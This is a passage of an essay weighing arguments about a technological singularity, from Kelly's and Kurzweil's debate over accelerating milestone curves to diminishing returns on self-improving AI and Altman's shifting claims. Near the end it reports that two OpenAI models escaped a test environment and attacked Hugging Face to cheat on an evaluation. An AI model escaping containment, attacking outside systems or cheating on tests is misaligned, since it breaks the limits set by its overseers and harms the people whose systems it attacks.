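The two columns are almost the same for prehistory and then diverge. Someone plotting these events in 1800 would have seen a straight line bend and level off at a gap of about 111 years. One point in the actual list shows the bend well. Modis dates the Renaissance to 1461 and the industrial revolution to 1775, a gap of 314 years, while a straight line to 1800 would put that gap at about 165. An observer in 1800 would naturally have concluded that great changes happen roughly once a century. That would have been a good forecast, since Modis dates the next milestone, modern physics and the automobile, to 1900.

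The same calculation also counters Drum's argument. With 2005 as the present, the expected gap levels off at about twelve years and never gets near a week.

So Kelly's claim about Franklin is false if the list of events stays fixed. But Franklin's contemporaries would have written their own list rather than use Modis's, and it would surely have included recent events. The first balloon flight with people aboard was in 1783, the French Revolution began in 1789, Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and Alessandro Volta announced the electric battery in 1800. The gaps are six, seven and four years, roughly what a straight line to 1800 requires.

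### Whether the acceleration is a trick of memory

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a general version of this in June 2006, a month after Kurzweil's reply to Kelly. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he first builds his own countdown. It starts when modern humans began to spread from Africa, 512 lifetimes of 80 years before 2040, and halves the remaining time at each step, passing through agriculture, writing and the printing press. He says every date is right to within about 10 percent.

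Schmidhuber then gives reasons to distrust it. He was born in 1963 and would very much like to see the convergence, so he may have picked events that suit him. Kurzweil had drawn on lists by several historians, but they were all contemporaries and may share a bias. Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who notes the Western printing press in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, history would converge in about 1540.

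His explanation is that people, and perhaps whole societies, give equal amounts of memory to longer and longer stretches of the past. The period from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much memory as the period from four to eight. If so, important events will always seem to cluster near the present.

This rule produces almost exactly the curve that Korotayev found. Suppose people remember one great event for each doubling of age, so that the events on the list happened 100, 200, 400 and 800 years ago. The wait after each event is then half its age, and the rate of events is 2 divided by the age. Korotayev's formula has 2.054 instead of 2. The only real difference is that his pole is in 2029, while memory alone would put it at the date when someone wrote the list. This gap of 29 years is weak evidence that the curve reflects more than memory, especially as compilers may leave out the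 latest events because they cannot yet judge them.

Modis takes the idea seriously. He says someone once told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet, and he wonders whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. But he thinks forgetting plays only a small part, because people remember the greatest events and because his forecasts depend mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, too short a time for anyone to have forgotten events that important.

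That deals with forgetting old events, but not with overrating new ones. Modis listed AI alongside the printing press within about two years of the date he assigns to AI. His new data set of 128 milestones also includes 25 that he got from ChatGPT and then checked, and a language model is trained on the same recent writing that shapes everyone else's view of what matters.

Korotayev tests the memory explanation in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?* (2020). He treats it as a case of the Weber–Fechner law, the psychological rule that people perceive differences in proportion to the size of what they are comparing. He concludes that the bias can produce a hyperbolic series, but that the main cause in this case is a real hyperbolic acceleration.

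Part of his case rests on a second list, which the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled without knowing of Modis's. The two lists share no sources, and they hardly match for most of the time between the first animals and modern humans. Yet Panov's fits a nearly identical hyperbola, with a pole in 2027, so either man's personal taste probably didn't create the pattern. Memory still could have, because both men were looking back from the same few years at the start of the twenty-first century, and the same events would have seemed near to them.

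The population data are better evidence because they don't depend on which events people find memorable. Korotayev finds a correlation of 0.997 between world population and the rate of milestones on Panov's list. But it is easy to get a correlation that high between two series that both rise steeply at the end, because the last few points dominate the result. The population data also cover only the human part of the list.

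Milestone lists from earlier centuries would help distinguish between the two explanations. One test would fit a separate hyperbola to the turning points in universal histories written in 1700, 1800 and 1900. The poles would fall shortly after each history was written if the apparent acceleration comes from memory, and near 2029 if it is real. Another test would use records that don't depend on anyone's sense of importance, such as the number of new species in each layer of the fossil record.

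In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams used a theory of successive phases in history to calculate when the acceleration would reach its limit. According to Korotayev, one version of the calculation gave 1921 and another gave 2025. The method is too crude to settle much, but the first date was only twelve years ahead, as the memory explanation would lead one to expect.

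## Whether minds can build smarter minds, and whether people inside a transition notice it

In his argument about the curve, Kelly does not address what would drive the growth. Vinge and Kurzweil expect machines to design better machines, which would then design even better ones. Kelly's second objection is that people may not be clever enough to start this process. His fourth is that if a great transition did come, nobody living through it would notice.

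### Three types of mind

In his essay on The Technium, Kelly points out that a chimp is hundreds of times smarter than an ant but cannot make a mind smarter than itself. A high intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee the ability to build a higher one. He sorts minds into three types:

- A Type 1 mind can imagine another kind of intelligence but cannot replicate itself.
- A Type 2 mind can make artificial minds equal to itself but not substantially smarter.
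- A Type 3 mind can make a mind smart enough to make an even smarter one.

Runaway growth in intelligence has to start with a Type 3 mind. Kelly says people assume they are Type 3 because they can imagine a greater intelligence, but a Type 1 mind can do that too. He thinks greater minds may have to evolve slowly instead.

Kurzweil answered that chimps cannot build smarter minds because they lack the prerequisites for technology. A few tens of thousands of bytes of genetic information gave humans a bigger skull, a larger cortex and a hand that can manipulate objects well. A chimp's hand looks similar, but its thumb pivots in the wrong place. Humans, by contrast, were already looking inside their own brains and simulating what they found. He expected them to reverse-engineer the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years, and then to run the same principles on much more powerful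 computers. He thought this was manageable because the genome, which contains the brain's design, compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes.

Those twenty years ended in May 2026. Powerful AI arrived in that time, but mostly by another method. Engineers choose the general layout of a neural network and a training procedure, and the training adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well. Biology loosely inspired neural networks, but nobody had to work out how a brain reasons before building them. Kurzweil had allowed for this, since he called reverse-engineering the brain only one source of intelligent algorithms. Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994* quotes Kelly as saying in 2026 that deep learning "worked much better than anyone predicted".

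The success of training weakens Kelly's objection more than Kurzweil's forecast. The comparison with chimps assumes that a maker has to be smart enough to design the greater mind, but training is closer to breeding than to design. Evolution produced human minds without understanding anything, and Kelly suggests that evolution could count as a kind of intelligence that has been bootstrapping itself all along. People could therefore make a greater mind even if they were too limited to understand it.

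By 2008 Kelly had mostly dropped this doubt. He wrote that nothing in the universe or in our minds seemed to prevent people from making a machine as smart as themselves, and probably a smarter one. He later became more skeptical again, calling superhuman AI a myth in the subtitle of *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017).

### How much each generation adds

Even a Type 3 mind might not set off a runaway increase in intelligence. Suppose the first machine is 10 percent smarter than its makers, the second is 9 percent smarter than the first, the third is 8.1 percent smarter than the second, and so on, with each percentage gain nine-tenths of the one before. Every machine in the series can build a smarter one, but none is more than about 2.65 times as smart as the original makers. If the gain stays at 10 percent, the 73rd machine is more than a thousand times as smart as the original makers.

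In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad says he thinks the gains from self-improvement will shrink. He grants that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect them to improve themselves by many further orders of magnitude. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Thorstad says these diminishing returns come from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove them.

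He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole computation will run at most ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power plants, which take time to build.

Thorstad's best-documented example is Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, so the industry needed about 18 times as much research effort to keep up the pace. But spread over about 21 doublings, each doubling took only about 14 percent more effort than the last. If AI did the research, and each doubling increased the effort it could put in by more than 14 percent, the doublings would come faster and faster. So progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if research effort grows faster than the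 difficulty.

Thorstad would answer that AI's abilities grow much more slowly than its hardware. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. If each doubling of hardware adds the same amount of ability, the percentage gain eventually falls below 14 percent. But Walsh's point about scales applies too. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. Nobody knows whether points or odds better reflect the ability to do AI research.

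Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher David Chalmers is more convincing. Chalmers argues that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and points to how much more Alan Turing achieved than an average person could have. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. METR's 2026 estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic is much better evidence than Turing's career, but it also covers only a short period of the field's progress.

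### "Thinkism" and slow experiments

In *Thinkism*, which he posted on The Technium in September 2008, Kelly takes a smarter-than-human AI as given and asks what it could do. He imagines that people recognize one on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says "not much" happens the next day. He is mocking a scenario in which an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, solves protein folding within hours, orders custom proteins by email and has working nanotechnology two days later.

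Kelly calls this mistake "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. No one can find out how a cell ages by reading all the papers and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain enough data. Getting the data takes experiments, which can't go faster than the cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but somebody still has to check them against the real systems.

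Protein folding was a good test, and both sides can cite the result. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as a laboratory can measure them. It did this by computation, as Kelly's critics would have expected. But it also depended on experiments, because it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century.

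*Think Twice* (2013) is a long reply to Kelly, probably by the futurist writer Michael Anissimov, though the copy posted that January has no byline. The first of its two points against Kelly is that a smarter mind needs less data. Ancient civilizations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but nobody flew one until 1783, so perhaps other discoveries could also be made by combining what we already have. In one study, half the participants recognized Napoleon from a portrait of only 42 pixels. This example is weaker than the balloon, because people who recognize him have already seen many better pictures of him.

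The other point is that an AI could experiment faster by running experiments in parallel, making them smaller and choosing them better. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that carries out 1,536 chemical tests at once, and argues that research sped up three- or fourfold during the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers appeared within six years. But radar was in use before the war, and the first jet plane flew a few days before it began. Even a fourfold speed-up would fall far short of producing nanotechnology in two days.

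Running tests in parallel also doesn't help when each test depends on the result of the last. If a treatment for aging needs ten rounds of trials and each round takes two years, it will take twenty years, whether each round has one trial or a thousand. But if a smarter researcher could choose the trials so well that three rounds were enough, it would take six. The reply's best argument is therefore that better choices of experiments might let an insight come from ten experiments instead of a thousand. Nobody can say in advance how often that is true. A commenter discussing *Think Twice* on the forum LessWrong accepted that superintelligence would be a big deal but expected the slowest parts of civilization, such as particle accelerators, to hold back the rest.

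Kelly's argument is strong for medicine and particle physics, but much weaker for mathematics and software, where a computer can do most of the checking. AI research is mostly software, and its experiments are training runs, which need chips and electricity but aren't limited by how fast cells age. An AI could therefore improve itself quickly and still take years to cure a disease. That would rule out an overnight transformation, but not one over ten or twenty years, which is closer to what Kurzweil forecast.

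*Thinkism* ends with two predictions that are hard to reconcile. Kelly says the singularity will keep retreating and never arrive, but then says that one day people will realize it has already happened, with benefits they had not expected. The first comes from his argument about the curve, and the second is his fourth objection.

### The neuron, the cavemen and the dreamer

Kelly argues that a change from one level of organization to the next is visible only from the new level. He asks the reader to imagine a neuron in a growing brain. At some point the brain has enough neurons for a mind, but each neuron has detected only a few more neurons joining, one after another.

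He thinks language arrived the same way, and illustrates this with a friend's joke. Some cavemen are sitting around a fire 100,000 years ago when one announces that they are talking. The others ask what he means by talking, and whether he has been drinking. When Kelly told the technology investor and writer Esther Dyson about the idea, she said that everyone has a similar experience every day on waking. A dreamer doesn't know that waking is possible, and understands what happened only afterward.

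Kelly therefore predicts that life over the next hundred years will seem ordinary. Things will speed up, but the speed will hide the real change, which is in "the rules of the game".

Kelly argues that the change is continuous and that people inside it cannot perceive it, but neither claim implies the other. A sunrise is continuous, and people can see it happening. According to general relativity, an astronaut falling into a large enough black hole would feel nothing special on crossing the event horizon, even though it is an exact boundary.

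His examples support the second claim less well than the first. A neuron can't notice anything, including the mind it belongs to, whereas people can form theories about their society. In the joke, one caveman does notice, and he is right. A sleeper who wakes knows it within seconds. Kelly's essay also begins by saying that there is "a visceral sense" of living through something like a singularity, with computers and the web. If a transition were imperceptible from inside, he could not know that one was coming.

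Language is still a good example for Kelly. It probably took many generations to develop, so nobody could compare life before and after it, and people needed language to describe the change. Writing, his other example, fits less well. Plato lived a few centuries after the Greeks adopted their alphabet, and he has Socrates complain that writing will weaken people's memories.

Nuclear weapons are a clear counterexample. When President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, he said that atomic energy opened a new era in the understanding of nature. Within two weeks the American editor Norman Cousins published an essay called "Modern Man Is Obsolete". In 1946, within a year of the bombing, the strategist Bernard Brodie described a change in the rules of the game when he wrote that armed forces had existed until then to win wars, and that from then on their main purpose must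 be to avert them.

Kelly could reply that the bomb was a new device, not a new level of organization. A more useful difference is that language changed the minds that would have had to notice it, and the bomb did not. Whether people notice a singularity may therefore depend on which kind it is. If people gradually merge with their machines, as Kurzweil expects, they may adjust so steadily that no single year seems like a break. If superhuman minds appear alongside unchanged people, as in Vinge's version, the people will probably notice. Speed also matters. Kurzweil allows sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, so most people who saw the end would remember the beginning.

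### What still divides Kelly and Kurzweil

Kurzweil ends his reply by agreeing that the singularity is "not a discrete event", so he and Kelly both expect a continuous transformation.

Kurzweil and Kelly disagree about what people can know beforehand. Kurzweil thinks we can date the change and say a good deal about life afterward. Kelly thinks nobody yet has the concepts to describe the important change, so any date will be for the wrong one. They also disagree about how the change will feel, and Kelly expects the century to seem ordinary to the people living through it. His forecast will have failed if ordinary people in 2045 agree that the world has changed beyond recognition. He will look right if they are living with very capable machines and still arguing about whether anything fundamental has happened.

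### Sam Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, describes exponential progress in nearly the same way as Kelly but reaches the opposite conclusion. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is one smooth curve. Kelly used that fact to argue that the singularity never comes, whereas Altman says that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is already past the event horizon. He expects living through it to feel "impressive but manageable", because each wonder soon becomes routine.

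If the curve looks vertical from every point, the fact that it looked vertical in 2025 was not evidence that anything had started. Altman did offer other evidence. Scientists had told him that AI made them two or three times as productive, and AI tools were helping researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

Kelly's reassurance is weaker. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the world had stayed normal because nobody had built superintelligence yet, and that being close to building something doesn't make the world strange. He also thinks most people had found ways to ignore AI more than they had adapted to it. His most serious point is that people cannot adapt to something that kills them or takes away what they need to live. The past looks flat only to those who survived it, so looking back gives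 little evidence about whether the next stretch is safe.

Altman has since changed his account of when the singularity begins. On a podcast in July 2026, he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Days earlier, two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not a singularity, since the models were pursuing a task people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. Riemer and Peter also thought Altman was wrong (2026, *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*). Then, on a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

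Altman placed himself past the horizon in 2025, inside the singularity in July 2026 and just before it in December. This could support Kelly's view that people inside a transition cannot tell where they are. A simpler explanation is that Altman never settled on one meaning for "singularity", which Sanders notes has no agreed, measurable threshold.

In December Altman also sounded much less sure that the transition would be gentle. He said he was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and that governments would need to limit how far AI surpasses people so that they can still understand it and predict the future. This is the limit on foresight that Vinge described, but Altman hopes governments can keep the world from crossing it.

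### What Kelly conceded in 2026

The reader who challenged Kelly on Substack in 2026 accepted his argument about the curve but was asking about phase transitions, which are sudden changes in how the parts of a system fit together. As water steadily loses heat, it gets colder until, at 0°C, its molecules begin to lock into a crystal. The reader thought new forms of coordination could reorganize a society in the same way. Changing a chart's axes can show that no rate of growth is special without ruling out such a transition.

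When Kelly admitted mixing up the two ideas, he accepted some points he had already made in the 2006 essay. There he wrote that a "phase shift" to a new level is real and will change the rules. His argument about the curve also stands, because the reader never disputed it. In 2026 Kelly separated the transition from one proposed cause of it, an intelligence explosion. He now thinks the transition could come long before an intelligence explosion.

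But the concession conflicts with Kelly's 2006 essay, where he says there is no discontinuity to map and calls the singularity a continuum. A phase transition, such as water freezing, is a discontinuity. He also expects the change to gather slowly over a century in which life seems ordinary, which is hard to reconcile with a transition that could come "any day now", unless it comes without anyone noticing.

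Kelly's 2026 note calls the belief that a singularity is under way an illusion. But if nobody inside a singularity would notice it, as his fourth objection claims, he could not tell whether that belief is wrong.
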